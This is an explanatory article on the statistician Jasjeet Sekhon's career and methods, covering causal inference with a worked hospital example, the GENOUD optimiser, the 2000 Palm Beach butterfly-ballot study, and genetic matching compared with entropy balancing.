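# Jasjeet Sekhon's career before he became Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer in 2026

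## Sekhon's career in outline and the statistical ideas behind it

Jasjeet (Jas) Sekhon is a statistician and political scientist who taught at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale and led AI work at Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. In March 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI unit, hired him as chief strategy officer. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, called him "uniquely experienced" for the role in a LinkedIn post quoted by Business Today (2026). Eight months later Sekhon left for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of the research he had published by then is about how to find out what an action changed when the people who took it already differed from those who did not.

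### Posts, dates and honours

Most of the dates below come from Sekhon's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), which dates his academic posts to the month but stops in December 2023. The rest come from press reports. For example, the month he left DeepMind comes from *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官加入Anthropic* (2026), a brief by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻) that dates the announcement to 16 November.

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
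|---|---|---|
| 1993 | University of British Columbia | BA (Honours) |
| 1999 | Cornell University | PhD |
| January 1999 to July 2005 | Harvard University | Assistant professor of government; associate professor from January 2004 |
| July 2005 to June 2021 | University of California, Berkeley | Associate professor of political science, and of statistics from September 2011; full professor from July 2012; Robson Professor from July 2014 |
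| July 2020 to about 2026 | Yale University | Eugene Meyer Professor, in statistics and data science and in political science |
| 2018 (2019 in the CV) to March 2026 | Bridgewater Associates | Head of machine learning; chief scientist and head of AI from 2023 |
| March to November 2026 | Google DeepMind | Chief strategy officer |

Sekhon's academic and commercial careers overlapped. He worked at Bridgewater during his last years at Berkeley and nearly all of his time at Yale. His CV lists three posts at once between July 2020 and June 2021, because he held the Berkeley chair for a year after the Yale one began. He therefore had a second employer when he published his papers after 2018.

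Sources disagree about when Bridgewater hired Sekhon. His CV dates his first post there, Head of Advanced Data Science and Machine Learning, to 2019. Sen's Reuters report on the DeepMind appointment gives 2018, as does the biography on Bridgewater's website, *Jasjeet Sekhon*. Another page on the site, *Greg Jensen and Jasjeet Sekhon Recognized as Top AI Experts*, gives 2016.

The best-supported year for Sekhon's start at Bridgewater is 2018. Chan (2023), in *How 9 hedge funds including Bridgewater, Millennium and AQR are thinking about AI*, reported that Greg Jensen, the fund's co-chief investment officer, sought Sekhon out that year. The Org's *Jasjeet Sekhon*, a staff directory profile, gives July 2018 as the start, but it deserves little weight because it also lists him as an associate professor at Harvard five years before the CV does. A looser arrangement may have become a titled job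 in 2019, which would reconcile the CV with the other sources. No other source supports the 2016 date, which is probably a mistake.

The end date of Sekhon's Yale post is less clear. The trade publication CRN, in *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*, called him a former Yale professor who had spent five years there. His homepage still listed the Yale title on 20 March 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Jasjeet Sekhon's Website*. But it also still listed his Bridgewater title, two days after Hassabis had announced the move, so the page was probably out of date.

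At Berkeley, Sekhon was also chief scientist of the Fung Institute for Engineering Leadership and director of the Center for Causal Inference and Program Evaluation, according to EGAP's *Jasjeet Sekhon*, a profile from a research network on governance and politics. He founded the *Journal of Causal Inference* with Judea Pearl, Maya Petersen and Mark van der Laan. The Society for Political Methodology's *The Society* lists him as one of two fellows chosen in 2019, an honour for methodological work with "a major international impact on subsequent scholarship". The American Statistical Association (2021) named him one of 48 new fellows two years later.

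### Eight patients, two outcomes each

Causal inference, Sekhon's speciality, is the use of statistics to work out what an action changed, as distinct from what merely happened alongside it. According to Chan, it is also central to how Bridgewater invests, since the fund tries to predict the ripple effects of events around the world. The method is easier to learn from a made-up hospital example than from the bond market.

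Suppose eight patients have the same disease, four severely and four mildly, and a new drug is available. After a month, a nurse scores each patient's health from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Each patient has two possible scores, one with the drug and one without it, which statisticians call potential outcomes. This framework is called the Neyman-Rubin model, after Jerzy Neyman, who used it for crop trials in the 1920s, and Donald Rubin, who extended it in the 1970s to data that didn't come from experiments. Sekhon wrote a handbook chapter on the model in 2008.

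The table below has both scores for every patient, which no real hospital could have. The last two columns show the doctor's decision and what then went into the records.

| Patient | Illness | Score without drug | Score with drug | Effect | Doctor gave drug? | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severe | 20 | 40 | 20 | Yes | 40 |
| 2 | Severe | 30 | 60 | 30 | Yes | 60 |
| 3 | Severe | 40 | 50 | 10 | Yes | 50 |
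| 4 | Severe | 30 | 50 | 20 | No | 30 |
| 5 | Mild | 70 | 80 | 10 | Yes | 80 |
| 6 | Mild | 60 | 80 | 20 | No | 60 |
| 7 | Mild | 80 | 80 | 0 | No | 80 |
| 8 | Mild | 70 | 80 | 10 | No | 70 |

Write Y(1) for a patient's score with the drug and Y(0) for the score without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average treatment effect is the mean of those differences over the group. Here the eight effects add up to 120, so the average treatment effect is 15 points. (Two scores per patient are enough only if one patient's drug does nothing to another patient's health. With a vaccine against an infectious disease that would be false, and the table would need many more columns.)

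Nobody can both give patient 1 the drug and withhold it in the same month, so half of the potential outcomes are always missing, however large the hospital, and an analyst has only the recorded scores. The drug actually harms none of the eight patients and helps all but one, but comparing average scores makes it appear to lower them by 2.5 points. The four patients who took the drug scored 40, 60, 50 and 80, a mean of 57.5, while the four who went without scored 30, 60, 80 and 70, a mean of 60.

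The comparison fails because the doctor gave the drug mostly to people who were going to do badly anyway. Among the four treated patients, the drug's average effect was 17.5 points. But without any drug, those four would have averaged 40, against 60 for the other four, a gap of 20 points that the drug had nothing to do with. The naive figure combines the drug's effect with this gap, giving 17.5 − 20 = −2.5. Statisticians call this problem confounding. The confounder here is severity, which influenced both the doctor's choice and the patients' health.

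More data would not help. If the hospital had eight thousand patients in the same proportions and the doctor kept the same habits, the naive comparison would still give −2.5, and the smaller margin of error would make that wrong answer look more reliable.

### What randomisation repairs

Instead of letting the doctor choose, we could draw four of the eight names from a hat and give those patients the drug. There are 70 possible draws. In 36 of them, two severe and two mild patients get the drug. Another 16 reproduce the doctor's split of three severe and one mild, and 16 more have three mild and one severe, which shifts the error in the opposite direction. In one of the two remaining draws, all the treated patients are severe and the estimate is −20. In the other, all are mild and the estimate is +50. The average of all 70 estimates is exactly 15, the true effect.

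With so few patients, the estimate from any single draw can still be wrong, often by a lot. The standard deviation of the 70 estimates is nearly 14 points, almost as large as the effect. With 800 patients in the same proportions, it would fall to about 1.3. Randomisation removes the bias, which more data could not do, and the random error that remains shrinks as the number of patients grows.

Randomisation does this even for confounders the researcher has not measured or thought of, because a draw from a hat does not depend on the severity of a patient's illness, their diet or whether they have family at home.

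### What adjustment has to assume

Often nobody can draw names from a hat. Sekhon's subjects have included elections and hospital care, where the voting or the treatment was over before the researchers arrived. What they have are covariates, meaning characteristics measured before treatment, such as age, past voting or, in this hospital, severity. (The timing matters. Blood pressure a week into the treatment would be a bad thing to adjust for, because the drug may already have changed it, and the adjustment would then remove part of the effect.)

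The simplest adjustment compares patients of the same severity. Among the severe patients, the three who took the drug averaged 50 and the one who did not scored 30, a difference of 20. Among the mild patients, the one who took it scored 80 and the three who did not averaged 70, a difference of 10. The two groups are the same size, so the differences count equally. Their mean is 15, which is the right answer, calculated from recorded scores alone.

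It worked because, within each level of severity, the doctor's choice was unrelated to how patients would have fared. Patient 4, who did not get the drug, scored 30, which is also the severe patients' average score without it, so that score could stand in for what the other three would have scored untreated. This condition, called selection on observables, is that who gets treated is unrelated to the potential outcomes once the measured covariates are accounted for. In symbols, with T for treatment and X for the covariates, the pair Y(1), Y(0) is independent of T given X. In a real sample the stand-ins would match only on average, so the estimate would be somewhat noisy, as it is in a trial.

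The condition can easily fail. A second doctor also treats three severe patients and one mild patient, but picks whoever looks frailest in each group and doesn't record frailty in the notes. Patients 1, 2, 4 and 6 get the drug. The treated severe patients again average 50, but the untreated one is now patient 3, the sturdiest of the four, who scores 40, so the difference shrinks to 10. Among the mild patients, the difference likewise shrinks to 6.7. The adjusted estimate is 8.3, a little over half the true effect.

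Both doctors treated three of the four severe patients and one of the four mild ones. An analyst who compared the measured characteristics of treated and untreated patients would find the same imbalance in both wards and could remove it in the same way, but the resulting estimate would be right for one ward and badly wrong for the other. No test on the recorded data can show which doctor made the decisions, because that would require the missing potential outcomes. The case for selection on observables has to rest on knowledge of how doctors in that hospital decide and what they can see that the notes leave out.

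Even if the assumption is true, each group must include both treated and untreated patients. If the doctor had treated every severe patient and no mild one, there would be no untreated severe patients to compare with the treated ones. The risk of such gaps grows quickly with the number of covariates. Severity alone makes two groups, but ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million, so most groups would hold one patient or none. A trial avoids this problem too, because the people running it set the odds of treatment. Sekhon has a paper with P. M. Aronow, James Robins and two others titled *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*. Without a trial, researchers with a long list of covariates have to compare patients who are only similar and decide which differences matter most.

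## Election data and optimisation software at Cornell and Harvard, 1993 to 2005

The first statistical method Sekhon published was a general-purpose search program, which he wrote as a graduate student at Cornell with Walter Mebane, a professor of government there. Genetic matching, his later method for choosing comparison groups, uses the program to search for which differences matter most. The study that first brought him wide attention, on a confusing ballot in the 2000 presidential election, also used it.

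### A search program for landscapes with many peaks

To fit a statistical model, a computer usually searches for the parameter values that score highest on some measure of fit. The scores can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a set of parameter values and the height is the score. Standard methods use the slope, or derivative, at the current position to move uphill, and they stop where the ground is flat. This works if there is only one hill, but if there are many, the search stops at the top of the one it started on, which may not be the highest.

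Sekhon and Mebane's program, GENOUD (GENetic Optimization Using Derivatives), searches with a whole population of trial solutions:

1. It scatters hundreds or thousands of trial solutions at random over the range the user allows, and scores each one.
2. It ranks them and picks parents for the next generation. The solution ranked r has probability Q(1 − Q)^(r−1) of selection, where the user sets Q between 0 and 1. If Q is 0.5, the best solution has a one-in-two chance at each draw, the second one in four and the third one in eight. Poor solutions keep a small chance, which preserves variety.
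3. It makes new solutions from the parents with eight rules. Four change a single solution, for instance by replacing one parameter with a random value. The others mostly combine solutions, for instance by averaging several or by stepping from one parent in the direction away from another.
4. It keeps the best solution unchanged, so the best score never falls, and replaces all the others.
5. It runs a standard uphill method, known as BFGS after its four inventors, from the best solution. Then it returns to step 2.

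The random rules are good at finding the region that contains the best solution but slow to find the solution itself. The uphill method is faster at that last step, but it can't leave the region it starts in, so it relies on the random rules to find the right one.

In *Genetic Optimization Using Derivatives*, Sekhon and Mebane (1998) tested GENOUD on three artificial curves with many peaks. On the hardest curve, the two highest peaks differ in height only in the third decimal place. The comparison method scored 701 random points and climbed from the best one. When the search range was wide, it ended on the wrong peak in 88.7% of 1,000 runs, against 0.4% for GENOUD. Doubling the number of points lowered these error rates only to 80.1% and 0.3%. The comparison method was fairly weak, though, since climbing from all 701 points would have found the right peak far more often, if much more slowly.

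The test on real data is more persuasive. GENOUD fit 22 of 24 data sets on US congressional campaigns better than a widely used commercial program did. In 16 of those 22, the estimates differed enough to change a political scientist's conclusions.

In one of the other two cases, GENOUD did clearly worse because the uphill step reached a mediocre peak early. Copies of that solution then filled the population, leaving too little variety to find anything better. When Sekhon and Mebane delayed the uphill step until halfway through a long run, GENOUD slightly beat the commercial program. They warned that GENOUD "does not eliminate the need for judgment, testing and patience". It also has no theoretical guarantee of finding the best solution in a run of fixed length, although a larger population improves the odds.

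Mebane and Sekhon's second paper titled *Genetic Optimization Using Derivatives* (2011) describes rgenoud, a version of their optimisation software for the free statistical language R. Rgenoud won the Society for Political Methodology's software award in 2012. Mebane, Sekhon and Saarinen released an update, *R Version of GENetic Optimization Using Derivatives* (2023), more than 20 years after the R version first appeared, and Sekhon was still its maintainer.

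### The butterfly ballot

Sekhon had been an assistant professor at Harvard for less than two years when the outcome of the presidential election of 7 November 2000 came to depend on Florida. In the certified count, George W. Bush beat Al Gore there by 537 votes and so won the presidency. Pat Buchanan, the conservative Reform Party candidate, received 3,407 votes in the first count in heavily Democratic Palm Beach County. That was almost a fifth of his Florida total, though the county had only about 7% of the state's voters.

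The county's election supervisor had split the presidential candidates over two facing pages, reportedly so that she could use larger type. Voters punched a hole in a single column between the pages, and the holes belonged alternately to the left and the right page. The top of the ballot worked like this:

| Left page | Hole number | Right page |
|---|---|---|
| Bush | 3 | |
| | 4 | Buchanan |
| Gore | 5 | |

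A Bush voter who read only the left page would correctly match the first name to the first hole, but a Gore voter who read only that page would match the second name to the second hole and vote for Buchanan.

Within days, several academics had posted analyses showing that Buchanan's vote was oddly large. Sekhon, Mebane and Jonathan Wand, a Cornell graduate student, thought the early evidence wasn't proof, because every state might have a county like this one, or the stray votes might have come from Bush's supporters. The three worked with Kenneth Shotts and Michael Herron of Northwestern University, and later with Henry Brady of Berkeley. Their full study, *The Butterfly Did It*, appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2001.

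### Comparing 3,053 counties

A surplus of Buchanan votes is harder to attribute to chance in a large county than in a small one, even when the percentages are the same. Suppose he is expected to get 1% of the vote in two counties and gets 3% in both. In a county of 100 voters, that is two extra votes, which could easily be luck. In a county of 100,000, it is 2,000 extra votes, about 64 standard deviations above the expected number.

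The study therefore measured each county's surplus in standard deviations. For every state, it predicted Buchanan's share of each county's vote from the county's Republican and Reform votes in 1996 and a summary of its demographics, such as race, income and education. If a county has m voters and each has probability π of choosing Buchanan, the expected count is mπ and the variance is σ²mπ(1 − π). σ would be 1 if voters chose independently, but their choices cluster, so the study estimated σ from the data and got 3.81 for Florida.

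For Palm Beach County, the model predicted 438 votes for Buchanan, with a standard deviation of about 80. His certified total was 3,411, which was 2,973 more than predicted. After a final adjustment for uncertainty in the prediction, the difference was 36.1 standard deviations.

Ordinary regression lets one extreme county pull the fitted line towards itself, which can make other odd counties look normal. Wand and colleagues used a method that can withstand bad data from up to half the counties. It calculates the gaps between every pair of counties' prediction errors and makes the first quartile of those gaps as small as possible. They used GENOUD to help with the fitting because the function being minimised is jagged, and methods that only take improving steps fail on such functions. A second step refined the estimates, ignoring any county more than four standard deviations from its prediction.

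Among the 3,053 US counties in the analysis, Palm Beach had the largest surplus. Jasper County in South Carolina came second at 28.3. One of its precincts was known to have had a broken voting machine, and Buchanan got 239 votes there while Bush and Gore got one each. The method picked out Jasper, which is a good sign that it works. The exact ranking is less certain. Palm Beach fell behind Jasper when Wand and colleagues left out the demographics, and it also came second in a version with more demographic detail, but it was an extreme outlier in every version.

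### Same county, different ballot

An outlier test can detect an unusual result but can't identify its cause. To find the cause, Wand and colleagues used the county's absentee voters, whose ballots did not have the butterfly layout. They called this a natural experiment, meaning a real event that assigns a treatment more or less as an experimenter would.

Buchanan received 0.85% of the county's election-day votes but only 0.22% of its absentee votes. That gap was 6.3 standard deviations from zero, and no other Florida county had a gap as large as 1.7. At the absentee rate, he would have received 854 election-day votes instead of 3,310.

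Wand and colleagues acknowledged that voters had not been randomly assigned to vote absentee or on election day. People vote absentee by choice or, like soldiers overseas, because they have to. Election-day voters might therefore have liked Buchanan more for reasons unrelated to the ballot. The main evidence against this explanation is that the other 66 counties also had absentee voters but showed no such gap.

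### Whose votes they were

The study also had to show that the extra votes were meant for Gore. Buchanan did well in precincts where Bill Nelson, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, did well. Reform candidates for other offices, whose races had ordinary ballot layouts, did worse in those precincts.

Wand and colleagues also had records of individual ballots, which showed each anonymous voter's choices for every office. Precinct totals can mislead because they lack this information. Among voters who chose Nelson, 10.2 per 1,000 also chose Buchanan on election day, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 who voted absentee. Applying the difference of 8.5 per 1,000 to Nelson's 269,835 election-day votes gives about 2,300 mistaken votes for Buchanan. About 90% of absentee Nelson voters chose Gore, so Wand and colleagues concluded that at least 2,000 of the mistaken votes should have gone to Gore.

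| Basis for the expected vote | Expected for Buchanan | Received | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting patterns in other Florida counties | 438 | 3,411 | 2,973 |
| Absentee rate, all election-day voters | 854 | 3,310 | 2,456 |
| Absentee rate, Nelson voters only | about 460 | about 2,750 | about 2,300 |

Even the smallest surplus is more than four times Bush's 537-vote margin. It also exceeds the margins in the *Miami Herald*'s unofficial recount, which ranged from a Gore win by 332 to a Bush win by 407, depending on the standard for reading incompletely punched ballots. A recount could not have recovered the misdirected votes, because a clean punch for Buchanan looks the same whether or not the voter meant it.

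### Objections to the estimate

Bush's aides explained the result by calling Palm Beach County "a Buchanan stronghold". Buchanan's sister and campaign manager, Bay Buchanan, called that "ridiculous" and said of the votes, "We do not believe they are all ours," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bay Buchanan Sees Something Peculiar in Palm Beach Voting*. The 1996 results don't support the aides' explanation either, since Ross Perot, the Reform candidate that year, did slightly worse in the county than the model predicted.

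*The Buchanan Vote in Florida* (2000), a web analysis dated 18 November, raised a more specific doubt. John McGuire, a Reform candidate for the House of Representatives, had received 2,651 votes in the county that the butterfly layout could not explain, so Reform may have had real support there. Wand and colleagues reported findings that bear directly on this doubt, though they did not present them as a reply. Within McGuire's district, McGuire did worse in precincts where Nelson was strong, while Buchanan did better. The records of individual ballots are clearer evidence. Only 1,000 of the recorded election-day ballots were for the Reform candidate for Senate, and about 59 of those were also for Buchanan. More than 2,300 of Buchanan's votes came from people who had chosen Nelson.

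Other explanations also fit the data poorly. Pre-election tests had found faulty voting machines in many precincts, but the pattern held across the county and the fitting method discounted outliers. Buchanan's populism could explain the pattern only if it had won over Democrats who voted on election day but not those who voted absentee.

The absentee comparison remains the weakest part of the argument, because the baseline of 1.7 per 1,000 rests on only about 30 ballots from people who had chosen to vote absentee. But even if every Nelson voter who would not have chosen Gore had chosen Bush, a clear ballot would still have given Gore a net gain of about 1,800 votes. For that gain to fall below 537, election-day Nelson voters would have had to favour Buchanan at more than four times the absentee rate. Nothing in the other counties suggests such a difference.

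Psychologists had reported in *Nature* that a two-column ballot confused people in an experiment. Shotts told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that he was sure the ballot had cost Gore the election but was unconvinced by the *Nature* report.

### What the courts did with it

The team described its legal work in "Law and Data: The Butterfly Ballot Episode", a 2001 article later revised for *The Longest Night*, a collection edited by Jacobson and Rosenfeld. Four days after the election, a Fort Lauderdale lawyer who was suing on behalf of two Palm Beach voters asked the researchers to be expert witnesses. They went, although he could not pay their fees or airfares. Sekhon told The Cornell Daily Sun, in *Election Battle Rages in Court* (2000), that he and his four original co-authors were "a politically diverse group" who agreed on the facts. Mebane was not sure the court would consider the facts,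 and said "the whole hearing may be over in 30 seconds" on a technicality.

In Florida they had to explain standard deviations and fitted models to lawyers and reporters. Two other researchers had made a chart of Buchanan's votes against total votes, which was cruder than the team's analysis but much easier to grasp. The lawsuit also improved the research, because Brady found a copy of the absentee ballot among voters' sworn statements and realised that it lacked the butterfly layout. The team compared absentee and election-day votes that same day.

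No court ever heard it. At a hearing on 15 November, Judge Jorge Labarga said that his concern was the law and asked the lawyers for any case in which a court had ordered a new presidential vote. On 20 November he ruled that the Constitution did not allow one, because it requires the whole country to choose its electors on the same day. On appeal, lawyers in a related case suggested adjusting the totals statistically instead. On 1 December the Florida Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge on a different ground, that the ballot was not in "substantial noncompliance" with state law. The court therefore did not need to decide on a remedy.

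The researchers wrote afterwards that "legally nothing was accomplished", and they criticised courts for handling statistical evidence badly. But they also saw a problem with holding a second vote, because the roughly 10,200 people in the county who had officially voted for minor candidates would know that they could choose the president. Richard Pildes, an election-law scholar writing in Jacobson and Rosenfeld's collection, thought the courts had good reason to hold back. Voters in a new election would be deciding afresh, knowing how everyone else had voted, so it could not recover what people had intended on 7 November.

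### Spoiled ballots, 2004 and case studies

More than 19,000 other voters in the county spoiled their ballots by punching two or more holes for president. Brady later examined 9,971 ballots with two adjacent punches and found that 83% included Gore and 16% included Bush. From the difference, he estimated that Gore had lost at least 6,600 votes in addition to the 2,000 misdirected ones, for a total of about 9,000. This figure is less certain than the 2,000 because it relies on guesses about what people meant by two punches, and voters also spoil some ballots that have ordinary layouts.

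In a 2003 paper, Sekhon and Herron studied double-punched presidential ballots in two other large Florida counties, Broward and Miami-Dade. They were concerned about representation, because a group whose members often spoil their ballots loses some of its say in who governs. In 2005 they published a study of whether a candidate's race affects how many votes go uncounted. With Mebane, Sekhon also extended the outlier test to contests among several candidates. His CV lists two short 2006 papers on the 2004 presidential election, one about why exit polls differed from the official count and the other about queues at polling places in Franklin County, Ohio.

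In "Quality Meets Quantity", published in *Perspectives on Politics* in 2004, Sekhon argued that studies of a handful of cases, like studies of thousands of ballots, need conditional probabilities and counterfactuals. A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has occurred. Suppose a historian examines five revolutions and finds that each followed a lost war. To learn whether defeat makes revolution more likely, the historian also needs to know how often defeated countries had no revolution, and how often revolutions broke out in countries that had not lost a war.

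Even a clear difference between those rates would not prove that losing a war caused the outcome. Countries that lose wars may already have been weak, just as the patients who got the drug in the hospital example were sicker. The historian has to ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened to the same countries if they had not lost.

The sworn statements from Palm Beach County have the same limits. Democratic lawyers reportedly collected 10,000 of them. One woman said she had studied the sample ballot, asked a poll worker for help and still punched the second hole. Statements like hers explain how the mistake happened, but because they came from people with complaints, they cannot show how often the ballot misled voters or how the same people would have voted on a different ballot.

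## Matching methods and their limits, 2004 to 2016

From about 2004, Sekhon worked on how to choose comparison groups when people differ on many covariates and few have an exact counterpart. His main solution was genetic matching, a statistical method unrelated to genes that uses the GENOUD search program.

### How matching can make a comparison worse

Matching pairs each treated person with the most similar untreated person and averages the differences in their outcomes. This gives the average effect on treated people, which in the hospital example was 17.5 points instead of 15. "Most similar" is hard to define when there are many covariates.

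One common definition relies on the propensity score, e(X) = Pr(T = 1 | X), a person's probability of treatment given their covariates. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin proved in 1983 that among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same covariates on average. A researcher can therefore match on one number instead of dozens. Outside a trial, nobody knows the true scores, so researchers usually estimate them with logistic regression. The simplest version assumes that the odds of treatment rise or fall steadily with each covariate. If a job-training course mostly attracts people in their thirties, that model can give a 20-year-old, a 35-year-old and a 50-year-old almost the same score, and matching on it would treat them as interchangeable.

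Another definition of similarity, Mahalanobis distance, combines the differences between two people across all covariates, after putting the covariates on a common scale and allowing for correlations between them. It works best when the covariates roughly follow a bell curve, but real data often include yes-or-no characteristics, or earnings that are zero for many people.

Matching can add bias even when it improves the balance on every covariate. Suppose the treated group averages four points more than the untreated group on one covariate and four points less on another, and the outcome depends on the sum of the two. The gaps cancel, so comparing the unmatched groups gives an unbiased estimate. If matching narrows the first gap to three points and the second to one, both covariates are better balanced, but the sums now differ by two points and the estimate is biased. In *Opiates for the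 Matches*, a 2009 review of the field, Sekhon warned that common matching methods frequently worsen balance in practice.

Researchers are supposed to check the balance after matching and revise their propensity score model until the groups look alike, but few reported doing so. In *Genetic Matching for Estimating Causal Effects*, Diamond and Sekhon (2012) examined 23 articles that used matching and had appeared in one leading economics journal since 2000. Only 11 gave any measure of balance, and only one gave measures for every covariate it had matched on.

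### Letting a search choose the weights

Sekhon and Alexis Diamond, who later worked at the International Finance Corporation, had circulated their paper by 2005. It won that year's Gosnell Prize for work in political methodology, according to Sekhon's CV, and appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2013. Their method automates the cycle of checking and revising. It defines the distance between units i and j as

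d(i, j) = √[(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)ᵀ (S^(−1/2))ᵀ W S^(−1/2) (Xᵢ − Xⱼ)]

Here Xᵢ is the list of unit i's covariates, and S is the covariance matrix, which records how much each covariate varies and how they vary together. Multiplying by S^(−1/2) puts the covariates on a common scale and removes the correlation between them. W has one positive weight for each covariate on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If the covariates are uncorrelated, the distance is the square root of a weighted sum, in which the difference between the two units on each covariate is divided by that covariate's standard deviation, squared and multiplied by its weight.

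When every weight is 1, this is the Mahalanobis distance. Researchers can also add an estimated propensity score as an extra covariate, and if that score gets nearly all the weight, the method becomes propensity score matching. Both older methods are special cases, so the search can return either one if nothing else gives better balance.

A small example shows what the weights do. Two people, A and B, took a job-training course, and four others did not. A is 25 and used to earn $5,000 a year, while B is 45 and used to earn $10,000. In the full data, the standard deviation is 10 years for age and $5,000 for earnings, and the two covariates are uncorrelated. The table gives squared distances, first with equal weights and then with a weight of 4 on earnings.

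| Untreated person | Age | Past earnings | From A, equal weights | From A, earnings × 4 | From B, equal weights | From B, earnings × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | $10,000 | **1.01** | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| 2 | 37 | $5,000 | 1.44 | **1.44** | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 44 | $15,000 | 7.61 | 19.61 | **1.01** | 4.01 |
| 4 | 33 | $10,000 | 1.64 | 4.64 | 1.44 | **1.44** |

With equal weights, A's closest match is person 1 and B's is person 3. Those matches are close in age, but they earned $12,500 on average, compared with $7,500 for A and B. Once the weight on earnings passes 1.43, A's closest match becomes person 2 and B's becomes person 4. Both groups then have average earnings of $7,500 and an average age of 35.

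The averages hide a new problem, however. A and B are 25 and 45, while their new matches are 37 and 33, so the groups have the same mean age but very different spreads. A good measure of balance has to detect this too. The full procedure, known as GenMatch, works as follows:

1. GENOUD proposes a generation of weight sets, for instance 1,000 of them.
2. The program matches the whole sample once with each set, producing 1,000 matched samples.
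3. In every matched sample, it runs two tests on each covariate. A paired t-test compares the means. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions by finding the largest gap between them.
4. It scores each matched sample by the lowest p-value from all those tests. A low p-value indicates a large difference, so the score reflects the worst-balanced covariate.
5. GENOUD builds the next generation mainly from the weights with the highest scores, and the cycle repeats. By default, the search stops when four generations in a row bring no improvement.

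The program uses p-values only as a common scale for comparing different tests. The software's manual page, R Documentation's *Genetic Matching*, explains that these p-values are not formal hypothesis tests, because no measure of balance always rises and falls with bias. Users can substitute a different measure. The search also ignores the outcomes, so trying thousands of matches does not select for the result a researcher wants.

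Sekhon distributes the method in Matching, a free R package he first released in 2004. The package also offers the older methods and lets users require exact matches on chosen covariates or set a maximum distance for an acceptable match.

### Tests on simulated data

Simulations let researchers measure a method's bias because they set the true effect themselves. For their first simulation test, Diamond and Sekhon borrowed a design from other researchers, with ten covariates and seven scenarios with increasingly complicated rules for who gets treated. They compared GenMatch with propensity scores from logistic regression and from two machine-learning methods, random forests and boosted trees. With 1,000 people per data set, GenMatch's bias never exceeded 2.4% of the true effect, while the highest figures for the other methods were 16.8% for logistic regression, 9.4% for random forests and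 25.9% for boosted trees. Logistic regression had less bias than GenMatch only in the scenario where the logistic model was correct.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the machine-learning methods because Diamond and Sekhon used the scores to match people, while the researchers who had recommended those methods for this design used the scores to weight people.

The second, harder simulation used covariates from a real job-training study, a true effect of $1,000 and only 445 people. The typical error below is the root mean squared error over 1,000 simulated data sets.

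| Method | Bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 48.5% | $1,611 |
| GenMatch | 4.3% | $512 |
| Logistic propensity score | 51.2% | $1,832 |
| Random forests | 81.3% | $2,223 |
| Boosted trees | 103.9% | $2,492 |

Selection on observables held in this simulation, yet three of the four methods did worse than no adjustment. Diamond and Sekhon had deliberately chosen a treatment rule that the logistic model would get badly wrong, so the table shows only that such failures can happen. Still, GenMatch started from an equally simple propensity score and corrected for its errors.

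### The job-training benchmark

A tougher test uses real data from National Supported Work, an American programme that gave disadvantaged people 6 to 18 months of work experience in the mid-1970s and chose the participants at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced its randomly chosen control group with people from national surveys, to see whether statistical adjustment could recover the trial's result. The methods he tried mostly failed. Later economists disagreed about whether propensity scores did any better.

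Diamond and Sekhon applied GenMatch to three overlapping groups of men that earlier researchers had selected from the trial, drawing matches from two surveys. The Current Population Survey (CPS) supplied 15,992 possible matches, and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) supplied 2,490. The table shows the estimated effect on 1978 earnings, with the lowest balance p-value in brackets.

| Trial participants | Result of the trial | GenMatch with CPS | GenMatch with PSID |
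|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's selection | $1,794 | $1,734 (0.21) | $1,045 (0.029) |
| Smith and Todd's selection | $2,748 | $1,631 (0.46) | $1,331 (0.089) |
| LaLonde's men | $886 | $281 (0.23) | −$571 (0.024) |

Only one of the six estimates is close. For that estimate, the unadjusted difference was −$8,506, so matching removed a large bias, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −$298 to $3,766. Sekhon had written in 2009 that the method could "reliably recover the experimental benchmark", but the table as a whole does not support so strong a claim.

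The best-balanced comparison, with a p-value of 0.46, missed the trial's result by more than $1,100. The data on LaLonde's men lacked a second year of past earnings, which probably affects who seeks training. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd also doubted that eight recorded characteristics could make former prisoners and drug users comparable with ordinary survey respondents.

For Dehejia and Wahba's selection, Diamond and Sekhon also generated a million random sets of weights and plotted the distinct matched samples that resulted. The estimates from the 64 best-balanced samples were all within $52 of the trial's result. Poorly balanced samples gave estimates from far too low to far too high, and some were right by luck. This helps explain how economists with similar propensity score models had reached opposite conclusions.

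### Entropy balancing

*Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects* (Hainmueller, 2012) introduced the strongest alternative to genetic matching. Entropy balancing assigns weights to people instead of covariates and does not need genetic matching's search. The researcher lists the features that must agree between the treated and untreated groups, such as mean age, the variance of age and the share who are married. A computer then weights each untreated person so that the weighted untreated group has exactly the same values as the treated group.

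Many sets of weights could do this. Entropy balancing picks the set closest to equal weights by minimising the sum of wᵢ log(wᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the equal weight each person starts with. This sum has a single minimum, which a standard gradient-based search finds within seconds. Genetic matching needs GENOUD's slower search, which can miss the best solution. It also either uses an untreated person as a match or discards them, whereas entropy balancing can give every untreated person some weight.

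Hainmueller tested entropy balancing and genetic matching, partly on simulation designs from an earlier version of Diamond and Sekhon's paper. Entropy balancing had the lowest error throughout. In the hardest case of a further simulation, with 300 people, genetic matching's mean squared error was about 2.6 times as high. On the job-training data, with Dehejia and Wahba's selection and the CPS, entropy balancing estimated an effect of $1,571, with an interval from $97 to $3,044. The genetic matching estimate of $1,734 was closer to the trial's $1,794, but the intervals are too wide for the difference to mean much.

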